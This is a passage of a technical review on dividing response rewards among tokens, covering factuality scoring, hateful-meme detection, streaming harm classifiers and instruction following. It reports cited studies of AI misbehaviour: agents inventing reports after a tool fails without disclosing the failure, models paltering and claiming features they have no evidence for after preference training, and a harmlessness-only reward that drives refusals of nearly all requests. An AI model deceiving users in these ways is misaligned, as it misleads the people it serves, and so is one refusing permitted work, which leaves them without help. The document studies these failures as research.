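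Few studies directly compare units of different sizes. SCAR did about as well with phrases as with single tokens, and with less computation, but in only one run of each. Chen and colleagues found that rewarding sentences was more stable and that adding a token stage helped. When He and Li removed the adjustment for each step of a response from their training method, average accuracy over eight benchmarks fell only from 59.4% to 58.8%, although the best result came after 500 training steps instead of 250. These results suggest that units larger than a token can make training steadier or reduce the computation it needs, but they don't show which size is best. The best size probably depends on whether the credit in a given task is concentrated in a few tokens or spread over many.

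Rewarding steps also requires finding where each one begins and ends. He and Li ask the model to put a numbered heading on each step. One small model did so in 99.6% of responses and another in only 75.4%. When a response has no reliable markers, their software treats it as a single step.

No practical unit size removes interactions between distant parts of a response. If the first paragraph of a report contradicts the last, the only continuous unit that contains both is the entire report. The two conflicting sentences could form a unit, but you would have to know about the conflict before drawing the boundaries. Bao and colleagues check pairs of steps for interactions, but they compare each step only with those shortly before it, so they miss conflicts with much earlier steps. Some requirements involve every unit. With a limit of 200 words, for example, whether a sentence makes the response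 too long depends on the length of all the others.

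## Honesty: true statements that mislead together

Some factual errors take up only a few tokens, such as a wrong year. A response can also mislead through several statements that are each true but together leave the reader with a false belief. Token rewards work much better for the first kind of error than for the second, as does the usual way of measuring accuracy, which checks one claim at a time.

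Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, break a response into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. They check each one against a trusted source, such as Wikipedia, and compute

score = (atomic facts that the source supports) / (all atomic facts).

On biographies, ChatGPT scored 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which can search the web, scored 71.5%. Many later methods also check claims separately, according to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), though one of them, VeriScore, uses neighboring sentences when it extracts claims.

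For a fixed number of claims n, this score is additive. A claim adds 1/n if the source supports it and 0 if not, whatever the other claims are. Min and colleagues state three assumptions: nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the source doesn't conflict with itself. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) point out a fourth, that true claims always combine into a true whole.

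### Errors in a few tokens

Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI. A third of them contradicted a Wikipedia sentence in a particular word or number. One biography dated Glover Teixeira's American citizenship to November 2023 instead of November 2020. Another turned a "Pitcher of the Week" award into "Pitcher of the Year".

Prefix values assign the penalty for such errors to the right tokens. Suppose a wrong year scores −1, the right year scores 0, and the policy gets the year right 70% of the time. The prefix value just before the year is −0.3, so a wrong year gets −0.7 and the right one gets +0.3. A Shapley split that deletes words is less precise, because a year can be false only in combination with the words describing the event. If neither "became a citizen in" nor "2023" is penalized alone, each gets −0.5.

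Detectors can also find these tokens directly. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the task as giving each token a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means that the token is more likely to be a hallucination (a false or unsupported statement). It evaluates detectors by precision, the share of flagged tokens that are wrong, and recall, the share of wrong tokens that the detector flags. The two combine into

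F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal states. The training labels mark whole phrases, which are often longer than the actual error, so training starts with a loss on every token and gradually shifts to a loss on the highest-scoring token in each phrase. The probe learns to focus on the most telling token, such as the final digits in "born in 2002". *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses some probes to find hallucinated names and other entities, and others to predict the reward for correcting or retracting them.

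### True facts about different people

Chiang and Lee found a biography of Dick Hanley, written by a Llama 2 model, that has him born in 1936 and dying in 1970. A swimmer of that name was born in 1936, and a different Dick Hanley, from American football, died in 1970. Because Wikipedia supports every claim in the biography, the biography scores 100%, but it describes a man who never existed.

To see how often this happens, they collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia. They gave language models five retrieved passages for each name and asked for a biography. Their corrected measure, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person, then checks each group against only the Wikipedia page that fits it best. Human annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models.

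| Model | Claims checked separately | Claims checked by person | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 16.4 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 8.7 |
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 6.2 |

The correction also reverses the ranking of the two open models. Llama copied more sentences accurately from the passages, while Tulu was better at distinguishing people with the same name. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate, recognizable biography for each person. The models date from 2023, and the shared names make confusion unusually likely, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about ordinary biographies today.

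Dick Hanley's birth and death dates are each harmless alone, but together they are false, like the street and house number in the discussion of Shapley values. A Shapley split therefore gives each date half the penalty. A prefix difference that uses the score of the text so far puts the whole penalty on the second date.

With more claims, the Shapley split can identify the odd one out. Suppose four claims fit the swimmer and one fits the other man, and mixing them scores −1. Adding the odd claim brings the penalty unless it is added first, which happens in one fifth of the possible orders. Its Shapley value is therefore −0.8, and the other four claims get −0.05 each. A prefix difference depends on the order in which the claims are written, so if the odd claim opens the biography, the penalty falls on the first claim about the swimmer.

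A false connection between facts can also be explicit. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, and the error comes from joining them with "because". A Shapley split gives each fact and the word "because" a third of the penalty. If the sentence is reordered to start with "because", a prefix difference puts the penalty on the claim about Tokyo's population, since the sentence could still have ended sensibly before that claim.

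### True events in a misleading order

A story can also suggest a false cause without any word like "because". *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. If the story mentions the outing first, the outing appears to have provoked the violence.

Zheng and colleagues built a test called MontageLie from such stories. They took summaries of books and television episodes and had GPT-4o mini list the events in chronological order. They then shuffled the events and had the model write a new summary one event at a time, with instructions that each event happened after the ones before it. The difficulty depends on

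shuffle degree = (pairs of events in the wrong order) / (all pairs of events).

The easiest lies have a shuffle degree of 0.80 to 0.90, and the hardest 0.05 to 0.15. In a story of ten events, the hardest lies reverse three to six of the 45 pairs of events. The test has 1,303 cases, each with a true summary, four lies, and paraphrases of all five. Some paraphrases use devices such as flashbacks, so a truthful text may tell events out of order. In a sample of 50 cases, human annotators found that nearly all the lies kept the original events but changed the meaning.

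The results are AUC scores, which give the chance that a method rates a true summary above a lie. Guessing scores 50.

| Method | Easiest lies | Hardest lies | Average over four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, with GPT-4o mini | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| AlignScore, which checks sentences | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, reading the whole text | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| DoveScore, with GPT-4o mini | 69.1 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

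The result for FActScore follows from the design of the test, because a lie contains the same events as the true summary and even a perfect claim checker would give both the same score. The result for whole texts is more worrying, because GPT-4o mini was given the order of events and still did poorly. If the response score comes from a judge that misses the lie, no method of dividing that score among tokens can add the missing penalty.

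DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' own method. It separates events from descriptive facts, which have no order, and computes

score = α × (share of events that are true) × (1 − shuffle degree) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptive facts that are true),

where α is the proportion of events among all the facts. Checking the order explicitly raised the average by almost 15 points over FActScore, but by only one point over reading the whole text.

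Newer models have a similar weakness with pictures. In *VisualMontage*, Hu, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that six models from the GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 families accepted false accounts built from authentic images in 62% of trials on average, compared with 8% when they saw frames sampled from the whole video.

Scoring order errors between pairs of events gives a simple example of a coalition game. Suppose each pair in the wrong order scores −1, and a story tells events 1 to 4 in the order 4, 1, 2, 3. Event 4 wrongly comes before each of the other three, so the story scores −3.

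| Event, in order of telling | Prefix difference | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.5 |

The Shapley split gives the largest penalty to the misplaced event, while the prefix difference penalizes the other three. Prefix values would move some of the penalty to event 4 if the policy usually continues such openings badly. Neither split shows the best repair, which is to move event 4 to the end, because masking deletes parts of a story without reordering the rest.

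### Caveats near and far

A caveat means little on its own but changes the meaning of the claim it qualifies. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." Splitting this sentence into separate facts can leave the population figure without the conditions that make it true. But if the sentence is treated as a single claim, one wrong detail cancels the credit for all of it.

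TriQua checks the central claim with its qualifiers attached, and the checking model marks which part is wrong. The central claim and each qualifier count as separate units, so a wrong year in the sentence about France makes one of its three units wrong. On 157 biographies by ChatGPT, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by 0.082 on average, a modest improvement over the 0.090 for VeriScore, which counts whole claims. For long documents, TriQua splits the text into chunks and gives the model only the preceding chunk as context, so it could miss a caveat several pages from the claim it qualifies.

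Suppose a claim scores −1 without its caveat, the caveat alone scores 0, and the two together score 0. The interaction is +1 because the caveat cancels the claim's harm, much as "not" cancels "terrible". The prefix differences again use the score of the text so far.

| Response | Prefix difference: claim / caveat | Shapley split: claim / caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, then caveat | −1 / +1 | −0.5 / +0.5 |
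| Caveat, then claim | 0 / 0 | −0.5 / +0.5 |
| Claim without caveat | −1 / none | −1 / none |

When the caveat comes first, the prefix difference gives it no credit for the harm it prevents. Prefix values would give it some credit if the policy might otherwise have left it out.

If readers are likely to miss a caveat that comes many paragraphs after its claim, the complete response might score −0.5. The prefix differences are then −1 for the claim, 0 for the paragraphs in between and +0.5 for the caveat. Deleting those paragraphs would put the caveat next to its claim and restore the score to 0, so the claim, the caveat and the paragraphs between them now have a three-way interaction of −0.5. The Shapley values become −2/3 for the claim, +1/3 for the caveat and −1/6 for the paragraphs in between, even though those paragraphs may be accurate.

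### Omissions

If a response leaves out a caveat, no token in it is responsible for the omission. Min and colleagues show a biography of Mary I of England that gets the facts right but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Their score does not reflect this omission, because it measures only whether the claims in the text are true. They also warn that the score may not suit writing with intentional or implicit deception.

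In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) study paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. In one example, an assistant praises a fund's strong past returns and leaves out its high risks. They found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made paltering more frequent and more harmful in two small Llama models.

A Shapley split can divide the fund response's penalty only among the words present, so it penalizes a true sentence about returns. With prefix values, much of the penalty falls on the token that ends the response. Suppose that after praising the returns, the policy mentions the risks 60% of the time, and that a response scores 0 if it mentions them and −1 if it doesn't. The prefix value after the praise is then −0.4. Mentioning the risks raises it to 0, for a reward of +0.4, and ending the response without them lowers it to −1, for a reward of −0.6. Training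 can therefore teach a model to add the missing sentence, but only if some of its attempts include it and the judge scores those attempts higher.

Noticing an omission often takes information from outside the text. *RCMN* (2026) tests models on misleading public messages and finds that they are much less reliable at identifying how a message misleads when the answer depends on omitted information or displaced context. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) studies headlines and images that preview news articles. It finds that misleading previews usually keep the article's topic but distort its perspective, and that correcting them often means restoring the missing context, with little other rewriting.

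Another approach is to decide in advance what a good answer must contain. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) wrote checklists for 1,813 questions. For a process, the checklist has one item for each step and another for their order. A missing fact counts as 0, while a contradicted one counts as −2 and adds 2 to the denominator instead of the usual 1. If a response gets three of four equally important items right, it scores 3/4 = 0.75 when the fourth is missing and (3 − 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.2 when the response contradicts it. These checks can detect an omission, but somebody has to know what belongs in the answer, and a failed check doesn't identify the token responsible.

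### Rules that require a disclosure

For some kinds of deception, a short logical rule can name the missing sentence. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, study AI agents that must read a file and report on it. Sometimes the tool for reading the file fails, and the agent invents a report. A language model answers 15 yes-or-no questions about what happened, such as whether a tool had an error and whether the agent told the user about any problem. A program then combines the answers by fixed rules. The first rule is

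deceptive = (tool had an error) AND (agent gave a substantive answer) AND NOT (agent disclosed a problem).

In one case, an agent had to summarize a briefing on media ethics. The tool returned an error, and the agent wrote a polished memo about three ethical dilemmas without mentioning the error. The rule identified the deception, but a language model that judged the case directly called the agent honest, and so did one that reasoned step by step first.

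If e, s and d are 1 when the tool had an error, the answer is substantive and the agent disclosed a problem, the rule equals

e × s × (1 − d) = es − esd.

When deception scores −1, the Möbius coefficient is −1 for a tool error combined with a substantive answer, and +1 for the error, the answer and a disclosure of the error together. The error happens outside the response, so token rewards computed from the response alone can't apply this scoring rule. Once a tool has failed, the answer and the disclosure form the same game as a claim and its caveat, and the table of caveats gives their rewards.

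A fixed bonus for disclosure wouldn't work either, because it would reward an agent for admitting a problem even if the agent then fabricated results. Another of Zhou and colleagues' rules covers this case. Other rules cover a file that lacks the requested information and an agent that pretends to have a document it never obtained. The final verdict is "deceptive" if any rule applies.

With Claude Opus 4.5 answering the questions, the method classified 90% to 97% of cases correctly, depending on the agent, compared with 61% to 71% when the same model judged the cases directly. But the test favored the method, because the test's designers broke the tools on purpose and expected deception wherever an agent gave a substantive answer without disclosing the failure. That criterion is almost identical to the method's first rule.

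### Contradictions and stated confidence

If a response says that a museum is open on Mondays and later that it is closed on Mondays, the contradiction comes from both sentences together. A prefix difference puts the penalty on the later sentence and a Shapley split divides it equally, whichever sentence is false. Suppose the contradiction has a reward of −1, and the first sentence is false, which adds another −1. The prefix differences are then −1 and −1, and the Shapley values are −1.5 and −0.5, so both methods penalize the second sentence even though it is true. An explicit retraction between the two sentences would remove the contradiction, so its value, like that of a caveat, depends on the claim it refers to.

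Stated confidence also has no fixed value, because the appropriate level depends on the claim. For example, under the Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts, a response that states a probability p for a claim scores −(1 − p)² if the claim is true and −p² if it is false.

| Stated confidence | Claim is true | Claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 |
| 60% | −0.16 | −0.36 |

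"90% sure" scores 0.15 better when the claim is true and 0.45 worse when it is false, so it is the better choice if such claims are true more than 75% of the time.

Prefix values can teach this. Suppose the response states its confidence first, and 80% of the claims the policy then makes are true. The prefix value is −0.17 after "90% sure" and −0.20 after "60% sure", so the more confident phrase gets 0.03 more. After "90% sure", a false claim gets −0.64 and a true one gets +0.16. If the claim comes first, the whole effect of its being true or false falls on the confidence phrase.

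A Shapley split requires a score for the claim without a stated confidence. If we treat the claim alone as 100% sure and score the confidence phrase alone as 0, "60% sure" gets +0.32 when the claim is false and −0.08 when it is true.

Whether a confident claim is honest also depends on the model's own estimate of the truth, which doesn't appear in the response. Liang and colleagues measure this estimate by asking the model about the claim in a multiple-choice question and recording the probability of its answer. Their index of indifference to truth is

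1 − |correlation between the estimated probability and the claim the model makes|.

It is near 0 if the claims closely follow the estimates, or consistently reverse them, and near 1 if the two are unrelated.

Liang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B in a simulated shop before and after training it for user satisfaction. When the model had no information about a feature that a customer wanted, it said the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after. They attribute the change mainly to a weaker link between the model's estimates and its claims, not to worse estimates. Two models could therefore write the same sentence, one honestly and one not, and token rewards computed from the text alone would be identical.

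## Harmlessness: harm from combinations and from repetition

A slur aimed at the reader is harmful in almost any response, so a fixed penalty on its tokens works well. Other harm depends on the rest of the response. Two parts may be harmful only together, like the street and house number in the discussion of Shapley values. A response may state the same harmful thing twice. Harmful-sounding words may also appear in a context that makes them acceptable, such as a news report that quotes an insult, a villain's speech in a novel, a warning or a refusal.

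Suppose a response scores −1 if it contains harm, no matter how many times, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the reward for the first part of the response, then for the second. Prefix differences are based on the score of the text so far.

| Response | Leave-one-out | Prefix difference | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parts harmful only together | −1 / −1 | 0 / −1 | −0.5 / −0.5 |
| The same harmful statement twice | 0 / 0 | −1 / 0 | −0.5 / −0.5 |
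| Frame, then harmful-sounding words | +1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | +0.5 / −0.5 |

Leave-one-out rewards add up to the wrong totals. A harmful statement loses 1 point if the response makes it once and none if the response makes it twice, so a policy that always repeats itself gets no penalty. Harmful words inside a frame get a total of +1, more than a harmless response does, so a policy could increase its reward by adding insults and disowning them.

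Shapley values have the right totals, but training on their return-to-go gives the same signal for all three patterns. Suppose the policy has written the first part and must choose between the second part and a harmless sentence. Choosing the second part lowers the score by 1 if the parts are harmful only together. The score doesn't change if the harm is already there or the frame makes the words acceptable. The return-to-go is −0.5 in all three cases because, as with the toy reviews, it averages the effect of the second part alone with its effect in context.

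Training therefore discourages a harmful combination at half strength. It also discourages quoting an insult to condemn it, so the policy learns to avoid subjects it could discuss safely. When a response repeats a harmful statement, training discourages the second copy, although removing only that copy leaves the harm in place. The first copy's return-to-go is still −1, so training should eventually remove both. If each copy's credit is only its own reward, the penalty on each copy weakens with repetition, because ten copies get −0.1 each.

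Prefix differences compare the choices correctly in all three cases. They penalize only the first copy, but once the policy stops writing it, the remaining copy gets the full penalty. An editor who deleted only the penalized words would leave the second copy in the text.

### Memes that are hateful only as a whole

The clearest measurements of harm from combinations come from memes, which combine an image and a caption. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) introduces a set of 10,000 memes. Its example is the caption "love the way you smell today", which is friendly over a picture of roses and mean over a picture of a skunk. Annotators tried to make each hateful meme harmless in two ways, by replacing only the image and by replacing only the caption. These variants stop a model from succeeding by reacting to one part alone, or to words such as "black" and "white",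 which are innocent but may be common in hateful text.

Half of the test memes are hateful, so guessing gives 50%.

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model that sees only the image | 52.7% |
| Model that reads only the caption | 62.8% |
| Average of separate image and caption scores | 63.2% |
| Best model that processes both together | 69.5% |
| People | 84.7% |

The average in the third row is an additive score, and it does hardly better than the caption alone. An additive score with a cutoff could handle a single meme and its variants, but it fails when parts of different memes are mixed. For the first meme, it could give one point each to the skunk and the caption about smell, give none to their replacements, and classify a meme as hateful at two points. But "Look how many people love you" is mean over a tumbleweed, so both of these parts would need a point too. The rule would then also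 classify the tumbleweed with the caption about smell as hateful, although that combination is merely odd.

Models have since come to do almost as well as people on this test. *Learn Before You Judge* (2026) reports 83.5% for a model with seven billion parameters after training on such memes, up from 63.4% before. Later comparisons of the caption or image alone with the two together are harder to interpret, because the caption is printed on the image and the image model can probably read some of it. In *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025), the AUC was 63.0 for the caption alone, 79.6 for the image alone and 87.5 for the best combined model.

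High accuracy on this test doesn't mean that models understand combinations in general. In *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (2025), a model scored 82.1% after training on these memes but 69.3% after training on a different collection. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) tested general-purpose models from spring 2026 on 354 other memes, without special training. Claude Opus 4.6 classified 78.8% correctly, GPT-5.5 69.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 68.4% and Kimi K2.6 61.8%.

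A right-or-wrong score also seems to teach models little about why a combination is hateful. In *ExPO-HM*, Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model to explain each meme before judging it. With GRPO and a reward for correct verdicts and formatting, it reached an F₁ of 74.5, slightly below the 75.0 of a model trained to give the verdict directly. The F₁ rose to 81.1 when they first trained the model on a moderation manual, then had it practice naming the target and type of attack, and added a reward for being confident only when right.

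### Words inside a frame

In *FBHM*, Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) built 5,000 memes from 500 templates, changing only which of ten groups each meme was about. The templates cover 25 devices, such as disguised slurs and sarcasm. Five of the devices are harmless, including replies that oppose hate speech. Models that did well on standard meme collections performed near chance on these memes. This result combines all 25 devices, so it doesn't show how much of the failure came from the harmless ones. Adapting the models with 500 examples from 50 of the templates raised their F₁, averaged over hateful and harmless memes, by about 30 points. The models could therefore make these distinctions but had not learned them from the standard memes.

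A policy rewarded only for harmlessness may refuse almost every request, because refusing is the safest response. The Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, gave a small model a reward of 1 when a safety classifier rated its output safe and 0 otherwise. On a test made up mostly of harmful requests, the share of safe responses rose from 64.7% to 100%, while refusals rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. With a reward that also covered helpfulness and penalized refusals, 98.1% of responses were safe and only 5.3% were refusals, though a stricter judge rated only 86.5% of the responses safe.

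A response can also be unsafe even if it contains a disapproving phrase. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a response that calls poaching illegal and damaging, then continues with "However" and offers instructions. A fixed bonus for expressing disapproval would reward the opening of this response. Prefix values would put much of the penalty on "However" if the policy usually writes harmful text after it, even though the word is harmless in other contexts.

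### Finding the token where a response becomes harmful

Companies that show text to users as a model writes it want to stop a harmful response before it is complete. This requires a classifier that judges every token, and training one requires token labels, which people find hard to agree on.

The Qwen Team's labels are close to prefix values. For each prefix of an unsafe response, several language models write completions, and a classifier rates the results. A token becomes a candidate for the unsafe label if at least 85% of the completions that follow it are unsafe or controversial. The Qwen Team warns that this can mark harmless tokens as unsafe, because a model may go on to write something harmful whatever the last token was. Another model therefore checks whether the prefix itself is already unsafe. The first token that meets both conditions gets the unsafe label, and so does every token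 after it.

Under this rule, a response that becomes unsafe cannot become safe again. If an insult comes before its condemnation, the insult's label depends on whether the judge finds the text unsafe without the condemnation. A prefix difference would restore the point lost at the insult once the condemnation appeared.

Li and colleagues label tokens differently in their FineHarm dataset of 29,000 responses. A language model marks the harmful sentences, and every content word in them, such as a noun, verb or adjective, counts as harmful, so even "email" is labelled harmful in a sentence about breaking into someone's account. They also had GPT-4o mini delete as few words as possible to make a response harmless. In principle, this handles repeated harm better than leave-one-out scores do, because the smallest sufficient deletion includes both copies. But a classifier trained on the deleted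 words reached an F₁ of 92.8 for whole responses, compared with 97.9 for one trained on the cruder content-word labels. Because the test only measures how well whole responses are classified, it doesn't show that the cruder labels mark the right words.

The table shows F₁ scores for whole responses. The last column is for classifiers trained on complete responses but applied to unfinished ones. The two projects used different tests, so their scores aren't comparable.

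| Classifier size | Judging the full response | Judging token by token | Full-response classifier on unfinished text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 82.0 | 79.2 | |
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion | 83.7 | 81.8 | |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 83.9 | 81.1 | |
| FineHarm, 0.5 billion | 95.7 | 95.6 | 88.8 |
| FineHarm, 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 97.9 | 87.8 |
| FineHarm, 7 billion | 92.8 | 97.5 | 78.6 |

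A classifier loses little accuracy by judging token by token if it has been trained to do so. Without that training, the largest FineHarm classifier flagged 37% of harmless responses.

The verdicts also come early. Li and colleagues' classifier needed 18% of a response's tokens on average. However, it also reads the prompt, and in this dataset, calling a response harmful whenever its prompt is harmful would be right 78.5% of the time. The Qwen Team had people mark the first unsafe sentence in 813 responses, and their classifier's first flagged token fell in that sentence in nearly 86% of cases. For responses that included the model's reasoning, the classifier detected the harm within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

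These systems combine token judgments into a verdict using rules that make each token's effect depend strongly on the others. Several monitors that *NExT-Guard* (2026) tested flag a response as unsafe if any token triggers them, so a second harmful passage doesn't change the verdict. Li and colleagues' classifier stops a response at the fourth flagged token. With exactly four flagged tokens, removing any one would clear the response, but with five, removing one would still leave enough to stop it. Nobody seems to have measured how much a second copy of the same harm lowers an ordinary reward model's score.

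Li and colleagues also used their token scores for training. They changed the DPO loss so that each token of a rejected response counts in proportion to its harm score. GPT-4.1 then rated the new policy's responses from 1 to 10, with higher ratings for less harm. The average over eight categories of harm was 4.2, compared with 3.5 for ordinary DPO. Four fifths of the gain came from one category, emotional harm, where the rating rose from 2.6 to 7.2. The rating for physical harm fell from 5.7 to 3.9, which was also the rating before any training. Li and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

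### Why safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that standard safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. Prefix values may explain why. Suppose a policy refuses a harmful request 90% of the time, a refusal scores 0 and compliance scores −1. The prefix value at the start is then −0.1. An opening that leads to a refusal gets a reward of +0.1, and one that leads to compliance gets −0.9. If the policy never changes course after its opening, every later token gets 0.

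Giving every token the whole score wouldn't change this on average. After a compliant opening, all continuations score −1, so training doesn't favor any of them. Later tokens get a useful signal only if the policy sometimes stops complying partway and doing so improves the score. If it stops one time in five and then scores 0, the prefix value after the compliant opening is −0.8, and the turn towards refusal gets +0.8.

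Training can also affect tokens further into a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses each token of 200 unsafe responses, up to position 128. In all three models tested, total suppression was about three times as large with staged training as with ordinary DPO. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with ordinary DPO, so even ordinary DPO has some effect well past the opening.

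A model's internal state may carry information about harm late in a response even when training mostly affects the beginning. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the markers that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of a response and examines the model's internal state there. The state at these markers separated harmful from harmless text more clearly as the response went on. The state at the last ordinary word separated them much less clearly, so a method that reads token rewards from the response's own words could miss harm that is detectable at the markers.

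## Helpfulness: completeness, constraints and length

A helpful answer covers what the user asked for, follows the instructions, gets its facts and reasoning right, and isn't longer than it needs to be. These qualities depend on the text in different ways, so a token reward that suits one can be useless for another.

| Quality | What it depends on | Tokens that could carry the reward |
|---|---|---|
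| A required format tag, or the right column in a database query | Almost entirely on a few tokens | Those tokens |
| Not mentioning X | One mention anywhere breaks the rule | The mention, or none if the answer complies |
| Useful information | Each repetition adds less | The first statement more than later ones |
| Completeness | What the answer leaves out | None, except the token that ends the answer |
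| A word limit or a consistent tone | The whole answer | All of them |
| Sound reasoning | One wrong step can spoil the result | The wrong step |

Even violations of a ban on mentioning something can be hard to trace to single tokens. For example, "It costs as much as a small car" breaks a rule against discussing the price, although none of its words is forbidden.

A single error can outweigh everything else in an answer, as the wrong number did in the Fibonacci example, so some methods score a solution by its worst step. Missing one requirement on a list can likewise outweigh meeting the rest. On AdvancedIF, a test with human-written checklists, the best 4-billion-parameter model in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* met 77% of the individual requirements but all of them in only 39% of its responses.

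### Repetition and word limits

Suppose an answer can make the same useful point up to three times. It scores 4 if it makes the point once, 5 if it makes it twice, because a reminder helps a little, and 3 if it makes it three times, because the reader gets annoyed. Another answer has five sentences of 30 words each and scores −1 because it exceeds a 100-word limit. The prefix differences use the score of the text so far.

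| Split | Same point three times | Five sentences, limit of 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix difference | +4, +1, −2 | 0, 0, 0, −1, 0 |
| Shapley value | +1, +1, +1 | −0.2 for each sentence |
| Leave-one-out | −2, −2, −2 | 0 for each sentence |

Prefix differences handle the repetition correctly. With Shapley values, the third statement has a return-to-go of +1, while ending the answer instead would earn nothing more. Training would therefore encourage the third statement, although it lowers the score from 5 to 3. Leave-one-out rewards penalize even the first statement. They also don't penalize the overlong answer, because removing any one sentence still leaves it too long, at 120 words.

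For the word limit, the prefix difference penalizes the fourth sentence, even if that sentence contains the answer and the first is only a pleasantry. Prefix values can correct this by penalizing the pleasantry. Suppose a policy always needs three sentences for the answer and opens with a pleasantry half the time. The prefix value is −0.5 at the start and −1 after the pleasantry, so the pleasantry gets −0.5 and a direct opening gets +0.5.

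Trained reward models don't always penalize repetition. In an example from Yin and colleagues, a token-level reward model gave high rewards to tokens in a sentence's second repetition, while their segment-level model gave the repeated sentences low rewards.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a reward for mathematical reasoning that accounts for the diminishing value of further steps. It measures the log-probability the model gives the correct answer after each step, and rewards the step only for the amount by which it raises this number above its previous maximum. If the log-probability starts at −3 and goes to −2, −2.2 and −1.5, the rewards are 1, 0 and 0.5. A step that repeats known information gets no reward. The method then divides a length penalty among the steps according to how much each contributed.

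### Separate rewards for separate qualities

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, gave each kind of quality its own reward model and its own unit of text. They had people mark errors in a small model's answers to factual questions. The annotators often disagreed about exactly where an error began and ended. They agreed reasonably well on whether a sub-sentence (a stretch between commas or semicolons) was irrelevant or repetitive, and on whether a sentence contained a false or unverifiable claim. Completeness applied only to the whole answer. The reward was

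0.3 × (sum of relevance rewards over sub-sentences) + 0.5 × (sum of fact rewards over sentences) + 0.3 × (completeness of the answer),

minus the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. Each relevance or fact reward was +1 or −1 and went to the last token of its unit, and the completeness reward went to the last token of the answer.

People compared the resulting answers to 200 test questions with those of a model trained on overall preferences. The new answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. They also contained fewer factual errors and less irrelevant or repeated text. People preferred them overall in 30.5% of comparisons and preferred the other model's answers in 24.5%, a difference small enough to be chance. The narrower judgments were also easier for the reward models to learn. The completeness model matched people's judgments on 70.9% of pairs,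 compared with 57.2% for the model of overall preference.

The rewards conflicted because extra information can make an answer more complete but less relevant. When Wu and colleagues lowered the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, answers became 46% longer. Removing the relevance reward made them 76% longer, and the policy copied large amounts of text from the source passages. One likely reason is that the fact reward favored longer answers. Its model gave +0.5 to 77% of the sentences in these answers and −0.5 to the rest, so each additional sentence added an average of 0.5 × (0.77 − 0.23) = 0.27 to the total reward.

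In *Rubrics to Tokens*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) later extended the idea from three fixed qualities to any requirement someone can write down. They trained a model to mark the tokens relevant to a given requirement, using about 63,000 examples labelled by a language model. For a global requirement, such as a tone or a word limit, the labels mark every token. For a local requirement, they mark the words that satisfy or violate it. If a required phrase is missing or a forbidden word is correctly absent, the labels mark no tokens.

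The method multiplies each token's relevance by +1 if the response meets the requirement and −1 if it doesn't, then subtracts the response's average and divides by the standard deviation. If one token in a ten-token answer supplies a required word, that token gets +3 and the other nine get −0.33 each, so they are slightly penalized even though the answer complied. If all the tokens are equally relevant, or none is, they all get zero. With this token credit alone, a word limit or a missing phrase would therefore have no effect, so the method adds half of the token credit to an ordinary advantage for the whole response.

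On average, this combination raised the share of responses that met every requirement by 2.5% over the strongest methods with uniform credit. On IFEval, a test of simple, checkable instructions, one model scored 85.2% with the trained relevance scores, 83.0% with uniform credit and 70.4% with random weights. On IFBench, a test with less familiar instructions, random weights did no worse than uniform credit.

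### Finding the tokens that matter to each reward

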